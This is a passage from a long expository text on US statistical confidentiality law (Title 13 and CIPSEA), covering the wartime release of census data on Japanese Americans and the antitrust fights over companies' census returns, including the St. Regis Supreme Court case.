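The Commerce Department hadn't asked about information that investigators might obtain by surveillance or interception, or about records that respondents held themselves, and the office did not address either. Section 9 expressly protects copies of census reports that respondents retain, but the opinion doesn't settle whether that immunity would hold against a section 215 order.

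The public couldn't read the opinion for five years. Government Executive's *Secret Justice Department Memo Reveals Census Data Is Off Limits* (2015) reported on it after the Justice Department released it. According to KSL's *US legal opinion upheld privacy protections of census data*, the department had first spent four years in court resisting a request from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a privacy group. Talking Points Memo's *Newly Released DOJ Email Prompts Questions About Census Confidentiality* later described a Justice Department email that surfaced in a lawsuit over a proposed citizenship question and revived doubts about census confidentiality. The opinion guides the executive branch, but it isn't a court judgment, and the office that wrote it could reconsider it.

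### Exceptions

Most of the exceptions in section 9 let one group of statisticians share data with another. The Office of Legal Counsel listed them in 2010. The Census Bureau may share certain business data with the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates gross domestic product, and with the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It may also give the Agriculture Department information for the farm census and give local liaisons certain address information. Congress also allowed some disclosures to a board that monitored the 2000 census. A few laws outside Title 13 make exceptions too, including one that permits disclosing certain information "without regard to" section 9.

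Records that identify people in the population census stay closed for 72 years under a 1952 agreement between the Census Bureau and the National Archives, which Congress wrote into law in 1978. The law applied that period only to individuals in population censuses. It generally set a period of thirty years for other protected records that reach the Archives, which would seem to include companies' returns. By then, most figures on computing capacity would be worthless to a competitor.

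Neither statute protects a respondent that lies. Section 8(c) makes an exception for prosecutions under Title 13, and CIPSEA lets an agency give prosecutors a return collected under a confidentiality pledge if the charge is that the respondent supplied false statistical information, unless another law forbids the disclosure. A company's answer can therefore be used as evidence against it, but only to show whether the answer was true. If a data center honestly reports that it used more power than its permit allowed, these exceptions don't let the permit office use that report.

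A separate clause in CIPSEA preserves Congress's existing authority to obtain data for a statistical purpose, including to oversee an agency's statistical work. The clause doesn't mention investigations of companies. CIPSEA also allows the Census Bureau, the Bureau of Economic Analysis and the Bureau of Labor Statistics to share business data with one another for statistics. The EIA is not in that group, so under this provision it could not share figures on a data center's electricity use with the agencies that measure the center's revenue and employment.

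### Penalties for officials and respondents

An official who leaks a return commits a crime under either law. Section 214 of Title 13 applies to current and former employees and sets a maximum penalty of five years in prison, a $5,000 fine, or both. The Congressional Research Service notes that a general sentencing law may allow a higher fine. CIPSEA makes willful disclosure a class E felony if the official knew that the law prohibited it. The penalty is up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both.

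Congress strengthened section 214 in 1976. Until then, disclosing information was an offense only if the employee lacked written authority from the Secretary or another authorized officer. Since 1976 the offense has depended on whether section 9 prohibits the disclosure, so an employee whose boss orders him to hand over a return has a personal reason to refuse.

Both penalties are for disclosing information. Neither clearly covers an official who reads a return lawfully and then uses it for a forbidden purpose without disclosing it, even though he has violated the limit on use. The penalties also largely exclude an investigator who receives a leaked return, because they apply to people who got the information through their statistical work. In either case, the Justice Department would have to bring the prosecution, and it may be the department that wanted the return.

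Title 13 also penalizes respondents. Under section 224, a company's owner or responsible official can be fined up to $500 for refusing to answer and up to $10,000 for a deliberately false answer. For individuals, the maximums are $100 and $500. Congress abolished prison terms for these offenses in 1976. In 1909, a factory officer who did not answer risked a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The duty to answer has thus become much weaker, while the penalty for leaking has grown.

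For surveys that the Census Bureau takes between full censuses, the fines apply only if the questions resemble those of a full census. An official must also publish a finding that the government or the public needs the answers and can't get them elsewhere, and a new survey needs at least thirty days' public notice. If the Bureau takes such a survey more than once a year, nobody can be fined for ignoring it, so a quarterly data center survey of this kind would be voluntary in practice. CIPSEA doesn't require anyone to answer a survey, so whether an EIA survey is compulsory depends on energy law.

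### No right to sue

Sections 9 and 214 of Title 13 do not give a company the right to sue if its return leaks, and neither do CIPSEA's confidentiality provisions. The company would probably want compensation more than it would want the person responsible imprisoned. The tax code, as the Congressional Research Service points out, provides both civil damages and criminal penalties for the unauthorized disclosure of tax information. The Privacy Protection Study Commission had wanted a similar civil remedy for people whose research records an agency wrongly disclosed.

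A company might still ask a court, under general administrative law, to stop an agency from making an unlawful release. It would have to learn of the release in time, because an order forbidding disclosure would help very little once a regulator or competitor has seen the figures.

### The same figure in three places

| | Title 13 | CIPSEA |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers protection | Collection under the census law | A pledge, and an exclusively statistical purpose |
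| Who must obey | Commerce Department staff, sworn temporary staff, local liaisons | The agency's officers, employees and agents |
| Public-records requests | Exempt, under *Baldrige* | Exempt, by definition |
| Demands from courts | Privileged, under *Baldrige* | Probably privileged, but the text is less explicit |
| Company's file copy | Immune | No immunity |
| Maximum penalty for a leak | Five years and $5,000, possibly more | Five years and $250,000 |
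| Respondent's right to sue | None in the text | None in the text |

Suppose a paper mill reports that it used 90 million kilowatt-hours of electricity last year, and an environmental regulator wants the figure for a case against the mill.

If a mill reports a figure to the Census Bureau under Title 13, the Bureau must refuse to give it to a regulator. The regulator can't get the figure through discovery or make the mill produce its copy of the form, but can ask for the mill's electricity bills.

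If a mill reports data to the Energy Information Administration (EIA) under a CIPSEA confidentiality pledge, the EIA must refuse to give that data to a regulator unless the mill consents and the head of the agency approves. But the regulator can use any subpoena power it has to demand the mill's own copy, and CIPSEA gives the mill no ground for withholding it.

If the EIA collected the figure without a pledge, CIPSEA doesn't restrict its use. The EIA may give it to the regulator if energy law permits, and a journalist may obtain it through a public-records request unless another exemption applies. The mill should have known this when it answered, because the EIA had to give public notice beforehand that the data could be used for nonstatistical purposes.

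## The wartime release of census records, 1942 to 1947

Congress can suspend any of these protections. In March 1942 it did so for the census, and for the next five years the Secretary of Commerce could give any person's or company's answers to any federal agency that wanted them for the war. The Census Bureau's director had campaigned for the change.

### The draft cases and the FBI's bill

In the First World War, officials could use the population census against individuals without a new law, because the firewall in the 1909 act covered only firms. The Bureau sent transcripts of individual answers to the Justice Department and local draft boards, especially for cases against men arrested for evading the draft, whose age could decide whether they had broken the law. Anderson and Seltzer quote a later census director, Vincent Barabba, who put the number of men at "several hundred".

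The Solicitor General had approved the practice on 26 June 1917. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, he reasoned that the director could supply names and ages because this did not appear likely to harm anyone. Men facing prosecution would have considered it harmful. Perhaps he thought that lawful punishment was not harm, but under that definition President Taft's promise that nobody would be harmed protected only people who had nothing to fear from the law. The Bureau also estimated the number of men in each age group nationally, so that draft officials could measure evasion by comparing the totals with the number who had registered, without identifying anyone.

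The 1929 census act then gave households the protection that firms already had, and the Bureau began refusing the FBI's requests. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, complained of numerous absolute refusals, including one about a Japanese American. The Justice Department responded in late 1939 by drafting a bill, which Anderson and Seltzer describe in *Discussion*. The bill would have opened individual returns to the FBI and to Army and Navy intelligence for espionage cases and "other matters relating to the national defense". The Attorney General or either military secretary could have demanded the returns whenever he thought doing so would serve the public welfare.

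William Lane Austin, the census director, led the opposition to the bill. The 1940 census was months away, and opponents argued that the bill would lower response rates and was politically unwise in a presidential election year. Early in 1940 President Franklin Roosevelt agreed, on his budget director's advice, not to send it to Congress. Austin reassured the public by implying that the law had required secrecy for 150 years, although it had done so for households for only 11.

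Roosevelt won the election, and in early 1941 his administration forced Austin to retire. The new director, J. C. Capt, had been an administrator at the Works Progress Administration, a New Deal jobs agency, and then handled patronage appointments for the 1940 census.

### Capt's campaign for repeal

Within days of his confirmation, Capt was working to revive the proposal. His version was milder than the FBI's. It let officials use individual census reports for the national defense program under rules that the Secretary of Commerce would write and the President would approve. Anyone who broke those rules risked a $500 fine or six months in prison. The Senate passed it in August 1941. The House Census Committee was suspicious and did not act on it through the autumn, although Capt testified for it.

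Four days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, Capt reminded Jesse Jones, the Secretary of Commerce, that the census law still bound the Bureau, and proposed an executive order to get around it. That effort failed. The budget director then refused to include the repeal in the administration's draft of the Second War Powers bill, so Capt arranged for it to reach the House Judiciary Committee as an amendment, in a letter that Jones sent on 4 February 1942. The committee quickly accepted the amendment.

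The New York Times, as quoted by Anderson and Seltzer, reported that the committee had voted to "take back the promise it made in 1940" and that officials wanted the data to find Japanese residents who had evaded evacuation orders. A senator from Vermont told a hearing in March that the Army could check its list of evacuees against the names in the census. The bill became law on 27 March.

In 1939 the FBI and military intelligence wanted the census records opened, and the statisticians blocked them. In 1942 the budget office was reluctant to open the records and one congressional committee had already stalled the idea, but Capt, the head of the Census Bureau, kept looking for another way to get it through. A rule that gives a statistical agency's head sole control over access, as the Trust Regulation now does, would not have stopped Capt, because he wanted the records opened.

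### Section 1402 and Executive Order 9157

Section 1402 of the Second War Powers Act let the Secretary of Commerce share any record, return or information his department held with any branch or agency of the government, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". The head of that agency had to ask in writing, and the material had to be for use "in connection with the conduct of the war".

The section covered records "now or hereafter" in the Commerce Department's possession, so it applied to answers that people and firms had already given under the old guarantee. It did not apply to other agencies, such as the Bureau of Labor Statistics, though the Federal Reports Act of December 1942 set rules for sharing data across the government.

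Roosevelt issued the regulations on 9 May 1942 as Executive Order 9157. The order prescribed the form of a request and set out how agencies would repay the Commerce Department's costs. If the information was "of a statistical character", such as data for planning a survey, the requesting agency also had to send a copy of its request to the Division of Statistical Standards, the office in the Bureau of the Budget that coordinated federal statistics. The Secretary then had to report what he did about the request. Requests for other purposes, such as finding a particular person, did not have to be copied to the Division.

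Section 1402 lapsed at the end of March 1947, and the 1929 act again governed the Bureau. Okamura dates the lapse to December 1944 in *The Myth of Census Confidentiality*, a statement to the federal commission that investigated the wartime internment. That date must be too early, because the Commerce Department was still releasing business data under the section in November 1945.

### Tables for the removal from the West Coast

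In 1942 the Army forced Japanese Americans on the West Coast out of their homes and into camps. Okamura puts the number at more than 120,000. The Census Bureau helped the Army plan the operation by supplying counts of how many Japanese Americans lived in each area.

On 14 November 1941, before the United States was at war, John Franklin Carter, a presidential adviser, asked for the 1940 census figures on people of Japanese descent "right down to counties" (quoted in Anderson and Seltzer 2023, *Before Pearl Harbor*). Capt sent unpublished data on Japanese Americans to the State Department on 17 December. Shortly after Pearl Harbor, the Bureau duplicated the punch cards, the machine-readable records of the census, for everyone it had counted as Japanese. It could then produce new tables on this group without sorting through the cards for the rest of the population.

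Calvert Dedrick, a senior Bureau statistician, reached the Army's western headquarters in San Francisco on 27 February 1942. He supplied counts for areas as small as city blocks and census tracts, which typically held several thousand people. Tom Clark, a future Supreme Court justice who coordinated the Justice Department's controls on enemy aliens there, remembered a census official showing him exactly how many Japanese Americans lived on each block. Clark gave this account after he had retired, but the War Department's own report supports the main point. It called the census "the most important single source of information" before the removal and said that the special tables became the basis of the general plan.

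Capt knew what Dedrick was doing. On 21 March he sent Dedrick a telegram telling him to be prompt and practical and not to be "hampered by old Bureau habits, precedents, and practices". He added that official and public recognition of the Bureau's work was important.

Section 1402 was not yet law when Capt sent that telegram, and nearly all of the planning took place in late February and early March, so the legality of the tables depends on the 1929 act. Okamura argued that they broke it on a massive scale, because imprisonment was not a statistical purpose and the act said that "in no case" could information furnished under its authority be used to the detriment of the people it described. Barabba replied in a December 1980 letter that Congress had attached the detriment clause to a provision about certified copies of individual returns, so the clause restrained the people who received those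 copies and did not cover aggregates.

No court has decided the question. The 1929 act gives Okamura more support than today's law would, because its clause referred to information furnished under the whole act, while section 8(c) of Title 13 refers only to information furnished under that section. Barabba was probably right about tables for counties and tracts, since the act banned identifying particular individuals, and nobody can be identified from a count of several hundred people. Kenneth Prewitt, a later director, said in LAist's *Yes, The Census Bureau Helped Make The Japanese American Internment Possible* that the figures revealed no one's identity but did show which blocks to go to. A count for a single block is harder to defend, because if it shows four people of Japanese ancestry among twenty houses, soldiers could find them by knocking on at most twenty doors.

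Barabba also pointed out, in a 1980 memorandum, that the Bureau published nearly all of these tabulations in 1943. But he described the published statistics as county figures, so the Army could not have used them to identify which blocks to search. The timing also mattered because, as Okamura said, the Bureau can't control what people do with published figures, but it could have refused to give unpublished ones to an army planning a mass removal.

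Anderson and Seltzer call such tables "meso data", aggregates for areas small enough that officials can use them to find and target a group. They criticize Hermann Habermann, the former chief statistician, for recognizing only individual records, which the law protects, and aggregates, which it doesn't. Habermann had also described the removal as the common good as the government understood it in 1942. They answer that officials disagreed about it at the time. Hoover, who had wanted access to the census two years earlier, thought nobody had made the security case for a mass evacuation, and a naval intelligence officer who had studied the West Coast community saw no need for one.

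### The list of names from Washington

On 4 August 1943, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau asked the Commerce Department for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington, D.C., area. His department included the Secret Service, which protects the president. Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II* reports that the Census Bureau supplied the list seven days later. The list contained 79 names, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In 1943, Census released Japanese Americans’ data* (2007). It gave each person's address, age, sex, citizenship status and occupation, according to the Honolulu Advertiser.

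The official reason was a threat against Roosevelt. In March 1942 Juichi Uyemoto, on a train to the Manzanar camp in California, told another passenger that they ought to have the "guts" to kill the president. Morgenthau wrote 17 months later, when Uyemoto was in a hospital with schizophrenia. The only connection in these accounts between Uyemoto and the 79 people in Washington is their ancestry.

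William Seltzer, the statistician who, with the historian Margo Anderson, found the correspondence, thought seven days was so fast that the Bureau had probably done this before. That is possible, but the speed is weak evidence, because the list was short and the Bureau had already separated the cards for Japanese Americans from the rest, which may have made the search easier. Seltzer and Anderson also found references to five later requests from law-enforcement or surveillance agencies, including the FBI, none of which concerned Japanese Americans. Fordham University, where Seltzer worked, says the Bureau did disclose information about other people to the FBI.

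The 1943 release was lawful. Section 1402 covered any record that the Commerce Department held, and Morgenthau could request the list as head of the department that wanted it. Seltzer and Anderson agree that the Bureau broke no law. A hospital patient's old remark had little to do with the conduct of the war, but the executive order did not require anyone outside the two departments to check a claim that a request was connected to the war.

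### Whether it was a breach of faith

Seltzer and Anderson still consider the release ethically dubious, because the people on the list had answered the 1940 census under a guarantee of confidentiality. Presidential proclamations for each census since 1910 had repeated Taft's assurance that nobody could be harmed by answering. In a statement published by the ACLU, a civil-liberties group, the national director of the Japanese American Citizens League called the news "another slap in the face to Japanese Americans".

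The Bureau's spokeswoman replied in 2007 that its wartime actions were legal and that privacy protections had since become far stronger. Charles Louis Kincannon, who directed the Bureau from 2002 to 2008, wrote in *Comment on Article by Anderson and Seltzer* (2009) that the census law of the time gave less authority for confidentiality than the present one, and that the concept of confidentiality was still developing.

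He was partly right, since the 1929 act had gaps that Congress later closed. But its central rule was much the same as today's, and Austin's Bureau had understood it well enough to turn away the FBI.

Using the 1940 census answers against the people who gave them was a breach of faith, even though it was legal. A better defense of it is that a promise based on a statute lasts only as long as the statute, and everyone knows Congress can change the law. This would be persuasive if Congress had changed the rule only for future answers, since people could then have decided what to say under the new terms, but the respondents of 1940 could not take their answers back. The Bureau shares the blame with Congress because its own director had sought the repeal.

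Since nobody could prevent another war powers act, Okamura proposed moving identifiable census records into the custody of the federal courts, which could seal them for a fixed period. The president would no longer control the files. Congress could still order the courts to open them, so the proposal would make another release slower and more conspicuous but would not rule it out.

### How the evidence came out

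For decades the Bureau gave nearly the opposite account. Okamura found that since the 1960 census it had advertised its confidentiality by claiming to have refused to give the War Department the names of Japanese Americans. A 1980 script for television spokespersons praised the Bureau's "steadfastness" and did not mention the tables. After Okamura challenged him, Barabba conceded in December 1980 that "a different account would be appropriate in the future".

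The Bureau nevertheless repeated the claim in a 1988 booklet. It wrote that the law barred employees from revealing identifiable information, and that "thus" the War Department could not obtain names and addresses in 1942. This explanation was wrong, because the law allowed such disclosures from 27 March 1942. However, no document found so far shows that the Army did get names for the West Coast.

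At a conference in March 2000, Seltzer and Anderson presented a paper, *After Pearl Harbor*, that documented the block-level tables. Prewitt, then the Bureau's director, wrote to his staff on 24 March, before the conference ended. He acknowledged that senior officials had "proactively cooperated with the internment", admitted that the Bureau had obscured its role for years, and apologized. He wrote that it was less clear whether anyone had also released individual records, but that even if nobody had, this could not excuse the harm the tables had done.

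He added that stronger laws and new methods of disguising data would prevent a repeat if the Bureau followed them. Better methods can keep people from using a block table to identify a household, but a stronger law offers only partial protection, because Congress could set it aside, as it did the existing law in 1942.

Seltzer and Anderson then looked for individual records. They found no trace of the 1943 list in the Bureau's files. But section 1402 required every request to go through the Secretary of Commerce, and the department's chief clerk handled letters to and from other departments and kept copies. The copies included Morgenthau's request and memos, initialed "JC", that documented the Bureau's compliance. Seltzer and Anderson presented these findings in March 2007. Prewitt called the evidence convincing and said of the old belief that the Bureau had released no individual data, "That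 can no longer be said."

The surviving files are incomplete and do not show whether the Secret Service watched anyone on the list, or whether the Bureau supplied names from other cities. On the West Coast, the most suggestive document is an order of 3 July 1942 telling Dedrick to consult Army officers about a Navy list of people of Japanese ancestry and find out "where these persons are at present". Okamura couldn't see how a census official would do that without names and addresses, but no record shows what Dedrick did. Anderson and Seltzer, who have also published evidence pointing the other way, wrote in 2006 that the question was still unresolved.

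Some of the gaps may reflect poor record-keeping. Kincannon objected that Anderson and Seltzer had hinted at a cover-up, although the Bureau's own archives held evidence of wartime disclosures. In *Rejoinder*, Anderson and Seltzer (2009) denied alleging an organized cover-up but did accuse the Bureau of systematically denying the disclosures after the war. According to Bookshare's (2023) summary of their later book, census officials drafted an official history of their wartime work but never published it.

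### Companies' returns

Section 1402 removed protection from firms as well as households, and the government seems to have used it much more often for business data. Anderson and Seltzer document nine requests between August 1942 and November 1945. The agencies included the War Production Board, which directed industry, the Office of Price Administration, which controlled prices, and the Departments of Agriculture, Labor and the Treasury. Five of the requests were for mailing lists, and the other four were for figures on individual plants. In 1944, for example, the Defense Plants Corporation obtained each plant's output of certain chemicals from the 1939 census of manufactures, along with its latest monthly production.

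The nine episodes are a minimum. On 14 August 1942 Stuart Rice, who headed the Division of Statistical Standards, complained to three agencies that they had not sent him copies of their requests, as the executive order required. He listed 26 requests from the War Production Board, four from the Office of Price Administration and one from the Tariff Commission about makers of sulphonated oils. Agencies had therefore made at least 31 requests in the 96 days since Roosevelt signed the order, all before the first of the nine episodes.

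At that rate, agencies would have made about 600 requests for business data over the five years. This is a rough guess, since demand may have been unusually high while the economy was converting to war production. Rice's letters also show only what agencies asked for, not what they received. But Kincannon pointed to two inventories of the Bureau's war work, dated 4 December 1942, that list releases of individual data on both people and businesses. Anderson and Seltzer say the inventories contain many business disclosures beyond their nine.

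The Commerce Department granted these requests routinely. On 17 August 1942 the chairman of the War Production Board asked for whatever "confidential industrial and economic information" his agency needed, with the details to follow. An aide forwarded the letter to Capt for action the next day, three days before the department formally agreed. In February 1943 the Treasury's War Savings Staff wanted lists of shops so it could send them posters for war bonds. The department replied that the Treasury Secretary had to sign the request, but that the Bureau was already preparing and sending the lists "to avoid delays". Secretary Morgenthau's letter arrived almost three weeks later. A written request from the agency head was one of the few safeguards in section 1402, but the department treated it as a formality that could be completed afterward.

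The department refused only part of one request. In 1945 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power and fertilizer producer, asked for figures on superphosphate fertilizer. A business association had collected much of the data privately. The department was willing to release the Bureau's figures but not the association's, for fear of "severe criticism from the Industry", and the Authority withdrew its request.

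Anderson and Seltzer find that businesses generally accepted the disclosures, many of which appear to have served economic planning or procurement. A chemical maker, for example, might want the government to know its production capacity because the government was also a customer. The Office of Price Administration is a more worrying case. In February 1943 it obtained lists of shops from the 1939 retail census, which would have been useful to officials enforcing price ceilings. The reply went to the head of its statistical standards office, which suggests that the agency wanted to run a survey, but the surviving file gives no purpose. Anderson and Seltzer did not trace the business data into the receiving agencies' records, so they make no claim about how those agencies used it. Their evidence shows that companies lost the guarantee, but not that any company suffered for what it had reported.

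The requests continued after section 1402 lapsed. Late in 1947 the Munitions Board, which planned military supplies, wanted confidential returns from the census of manufactures. After long consultations with the Justice Department, officials agreed that the Bureau would release the returns only if the firms that had filed them waived confidentiality. In July 1948 the Bureau proposed a similar arrangement when the tax authorities asked what the Zigler Canning Company had reported. Charles Sawyer, who had been Secretary of Commerce for two months, hesitated before signing the letter. He asked his lawyers whether it was "good government practice" for the prohibition on disclosure to apply even to the heads of other departments, such as the Commissioner of Internal Revenue.

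## Antitrust investigators and companies' statistical returns

Antitrust lawyers at the Justice Department thought the prohibition should not stop them, and they could cite the Federal Reports Act for data held outside the Census Bureau. Congress had passed the act in December 1942, mainly to keep agencies from sending businesses duplicate questions. It let the director of the Bureau of the Budget order one agency to share information with another. The director, Harold Smith, complained that "strict and rather unimaginative observance" of confidentiality forced agencies to collect figures that other agencies already held.

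Smith was replying to Bruce Fleming, who worked for a maker of electrical heating equipment. Fleming supported the bill but warned that businessmen had "grave doubt" about how confidentially officials handled their reports. Many suspected that the financial reports they sent to the Treasury ended up at the Labor Department. Anderson and Seltzer, who found the letters, show that the new law soon gave businessmen more reason for such doubts.

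### Section 4(b) and the power to subpoena

Under section 4(b) of the Act, an agency could pass on what a company had told it in any of four cases. It could release the information as totals or summaries, release answers it had not declared confidential when it collected them, or release answers with the company's consent. It could also release confidential answers to another agency that had "authority to collect the information itself", provided that companies faced criminal penalties for refusing to answer that agency.

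Statisticians took the last condition to mean that two agencies with the power to run the same compulsory survey could share one set of forms. The Justice Department came to read it much more broadly. A grand jury investigating a company could subpoena its figures, and a court could punish anyone who defied the subpoena. The department's lawyers argued that the department therefore met the condition and could read the figures in a statistical agency's files. On that reading, a confidentiality pledge gave a company under investigation very little protection, since a grand jury can subpoena most business records. In the late 1930s Stuart Rice and his colleagues had drafted a bill to restrict sharing for "taxation, regulation, or investigation", but the four conditions in section 4(b) did not mention the purpose of a request.

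The dispute began in 1945, when the Justice Department asked the War Production Board and the Bureau of Mines for figures on individual oil companies, which it planned to give to its Antitrust Division. Clem Linnenberg, who worked for Rice, thought the department failed the test because it could not compel a company to answer. It could only recommend that a grand jury, an arm of the court, ask the court for a subpoena. Linnenberg's reading was the better one, since the condition required the receiving agency to have the authority "itself".

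But Linnenberg could not find anyone with the power to enforce his reading. He wrote that nothing in the Act let the Budget Bureau order the Justice Department to "stop pestering the Bureau of Mines", or order the Bureau of Mines to refuse. The Budget Bureau could threaten to withhold its approval from future questionnaires, but that would have punished the statisticians by ending their surveys, so he recommended persuasion instead.

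The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, had a similar complaint about the Census Bureau. In 1953 its chairman, Edward Howrey, told a committee reviewing the Bureau's work that the Bureau gave the FTC only what it gave the public, even though the FTC had the authority to demand the same figures from companies itself. The committee sympathized with agencies that wanted to avoid a duplicate survey but concluded that the Bureau "cannot grant that wish". It suggested letting a company ask the Bureau in writing to send a copy of its answers to another agency.

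### The Bureau of Mines, 1957 to 1958

The Bureau of Mines, part of the Interior Department, relied on oil companies to report voluntarily. Each company ticked a box on the questionnaire to say whether the bureau could disclose its individual data. If the company ticked "no", the department promised to keep the data confidential, except that it might show them to defense agencies. No statute like Title 13 backed this promise.

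Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal in 1956 disrupted oil supplies to western Europe, and the Eisenhower administration helped American companies redirect crude oil there. American gasoline prices rose sharply in January 1957. At a Senate hearing, Estes Kefauver asked an assistant secretary of the interior what he would do if gasoline went up by fifty cents a gallon. The official said he had no authority to do anything, which Kefauver called "the most outrageous statement I have ever heard". To repair the damage, Interior Secretary Fred Seaton told Congress on 14 February that he would cooperate with the Justice Department's antitrust investigation of the oil industry.

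Five days later Attorney General Herbert Brownell asked Seaton to let the FBI and Justice Department staff inspect and copy all the Interior Department's petroleum files. A grand jury was due to meet on 4 March. Marling Ankeny, the director of the Bureau of Mines, answered that companies might stop reporting if they concluded the promise did not bind the Justice Department. The Interior Department backed him and refused to open the confidential files.

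Brownell tried again in August with a softer request. His staff would only study the records, and the two departments would discuss later which ones he could use. Ankeny objected as strongly as before, but this time his superiors overruled him. On 5 September 1957 the acting secretary, Hatfield Chilson, wrote to Brownell that the department "will be guided by your opinion" and that he had ordered the bureau to open its files. The law had not changed since March. Brownell was a former chairman of the Republican National Committee and President Eisenhower's main adviser on domestic policy, and Anderson and Seltzer don't find the reversal surprising.

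In April 1958 the Justice Department asked for copies of individual companies' returns for 1956 and 1957. Ankeny warned that this would set a precedent for the whole government. He also pointed out that a few firms accounted for most of the production he was measuring, so the statistics would be worthless if one large firm stopped cooperating. The survey was voluntary, so he could not compel firms to answer. He proposed that the department subpoena the companies for what it needed.

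The grand jury indicted 29 oil companies on 29 May for conspiring to raise prices after the Suez crisis. That August Raymond Bowman, who had succeeded Rice as the government's chief statistical official, asked both departments to release nothing until they had met with him. The meetings failed, and on 28 November his colleague Peyton Stapp conceded defeat in a memorandum to the deputy budget director, Elmer Staats. Stapp would not put his disagreement in a letter to the Interior Secretary, because a letter would have committed the Budget Bureau either to a dispute it wasn't prepared for or to some form of consent, which he did not want it to give.

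Stapp proposed a new policy against giving statistical returns to agencies that would use them for law enforcement, regulation or taxation. He wanted to issue it without mentioning the oil companies. "The fewer people who know about this Interior case the better", he wrote, because publicity could damage the whole statistical system. Staats doubted that the Budget Bureau could forbid such releases and suggested a statement discouraging them instead.

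Stapp had good reason to fear publicity, since companies that lost faith in one pledge might well stop answering other surveys. But his solution meant that companies would keep reporting under pledges that officials privately knew they could not enforce. It also made the episode harder for later officials to learn from. Stapp himself wrote that he knew of no earlier case of law-enforcement agencies receiving such data, although his own office had been tracking the wartime releases of census records only 16 years before.

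In February 1960 a judge in Tulsa acquitted the oil companies after the prosecution presented its evidence. Anderson and Seltzer found no sign that the dispute over the bureau's data played a part in the trial. The returns may have helped investigators obtain the indictment, but there is no evidence that breaking the pledge helped the government in court.

### Why investigators wanted census forms

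The Justice Department and the FTC could not use the Federal Reports Act to get access to the Census Bureau's own files, because Title 13 specifically protected those files. Edwin Goldfield, an assistant director of the Bureau in the 1950s, recalled in a 1991 interview that FTC staff came to him with a list of companies whose census returns they wanted to see. He refused, but told them they could copy a blank census form, put the FTC's name on it and require any company they were investigating to fill it in.

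They said that would not work. As Goldfield remembered it, they expected a company to fill in its census form honestly because it had been guaranteed confidentiality. If the FTC asked the same questions itself, it would be "like asking them to testify against themselves". They wanted to present the census form in court as the company's own admission that it dominated its industry.

Goldfield was recalling a conversation more than thirty years old, in which he had argued against the staff he was describing. In 1962 the FTC gave Congress a more mundane explanation, that census reports were a convenient source of figures companies had already compiled. Both motives are plausible, but if the staff Goldfield met had wanted only convenience, they could easily have accepted his suggestion. By his account, companies wrote candidly because they expected no investigator to read their answers. They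 would have less reason to do so once investigators began producing the forms in court, so the forms would not stay useful for long.

### The file copy in court

Census officials had unintentionally given investigators another way to get the forms. They sent companies a spare blank form marked "Keep this copy for your file", so that a company could answer follow-up questions and fill in the next census consistently. The FTC realized that it could subpoena these copies from the companies.

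Two federal appeals courts disagreed about whether the FTC could demand companies' file copies of their census returns. In April 1960 the Seventh Circuit ruled for Beatrice Foods, holding that the government had promised confidentiality and that the FTC could not obtain indirectly what it was barred from obtaining directly. In December the Second Circuit ruled against the St. Regis Paper Company. The FTC had been investigating since 1956 whether St. Regis's acquisitions of other companies broke antitrust law, and in July 1959 it had declared the company in default, with a penalty of $100 a day. By April 1960 St. Regis had supplied everything except its file copies from the 1958 census.

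The FTC wanted the copies, but the Commerce Department and the Budget Bureau opposed handing them over. The Solicitor General, who argues the government's cases in the Supreme Court, told the justices that the law should protect the file copies, though not the facts in them. In June 1961, while the case was still pending, census director Richard Scammon learned that the Antitrust Division planned to subpoena another file copy, this one from a banana company. He pleaded with the division's head not to do it, warning that the court cases had already made companies suspicious.

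The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the FTC in *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* on 11 December 1961. Justice Tom Clark, who had seen the Census Bureau's block counts in San Francisco in 1942 and had later been Attorney General, wrote the majority opinion. He reasoned that section 9 restricted what officials could do with the reports they received, but neither required a company to keep a copy nor protected one it chose to keep. He also reasoned that courts should not suppress useful evidence unless a statute, read strictly, required it, and that Congress had expressly protected similar reports when it wanted to. Clark added that the FTC could apparently demand the same information from St. Regis in a special report.

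Justice Black dissented in *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States*, joined by Justices Whittaker and Stewart. He started from the Census Bureau's promise, on the census form, that companies' reports could not be used "for purposes of taxation, investigation, or regulation". The Bureau does none of these things, so a promise that restrained only the Bureau would have been pointless, and Black concluded that it had to bind the agencies that do them. He accused the majority of "picayunish haggling" over the promise's scope.

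Clark had the better reading of the statute, which named Commerce Department staff and did not mention companies' copies, but Black better understood the form. The Bureau had printed a promise about the whole government on it, although the statute gave the Bureau control only over its own department. It is less clear that officials had promised to protect the file copies specifically. When Congressman August Johansen later asked for examples of such assurances, the Budget Bureau offered two, according to the House Committee on Post Office and Civil Service's *Confidentiality of Census Reports* (1962). Both dated from the second half of 1960, after the Seventh Circuit had ruled.

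The justices' private papers suggest that most of them thought the copies were a side issue. Clark spent seven pages of an eight-page memorandum on the company's obstruction and the fines, and only the last page on the census. Chief Justice Earl Warren was undecided about the copies but thought the question "not so terribly important". He reasoned that the FTC could find the same facts by "spade work", and that a company that wanted to thwart it could destroy its copies. Companies could indeed do this, but it was a poor argument for the ruling, which gave them a reason to. The Secretary of Commerce told Congress the following year that some companies had already destroyed their copies.

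### Celler's case for sharing

Clark had written that Congress could amend the law if it disliked the result, and by the summer of 1962 a House subcommittee was considering six bills to protect file copies. Emanuel Celler, the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, instead proposed repealing the secrecy of the original returns too, so that antitrust investigators could read them at the Census Bureau.

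Celler argued that any agency enforcing the law should be able to use information in another agency's files. Otherwise, he said, the administration of justice became "blind man's buff, played by different departments of the same government". He said the statisticians' secrecy threatened free enterprise, which depended on enforcing the antitrust laws, and democracy, which depended on the public knowing what its government knew. He named the Census Bureau, the Bureau of Mines and the Budget Bureau among the worst offenders.

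Celler's argument is strongest where companies have already given one agency exactly what another needs. Sharing the returns then saves everyone money, and it is hard to justify to taxpayers why one agency can't read what another holds. But Celler assumed that the returns would stay as accurate once investigators could read them. Scammon told the subcommittee that companies would respond with "just as dubious a set of reports as the imagination of man can devise". He argued that this would hurt the FTC too, because it wanted the returns only as long as they were reliable.

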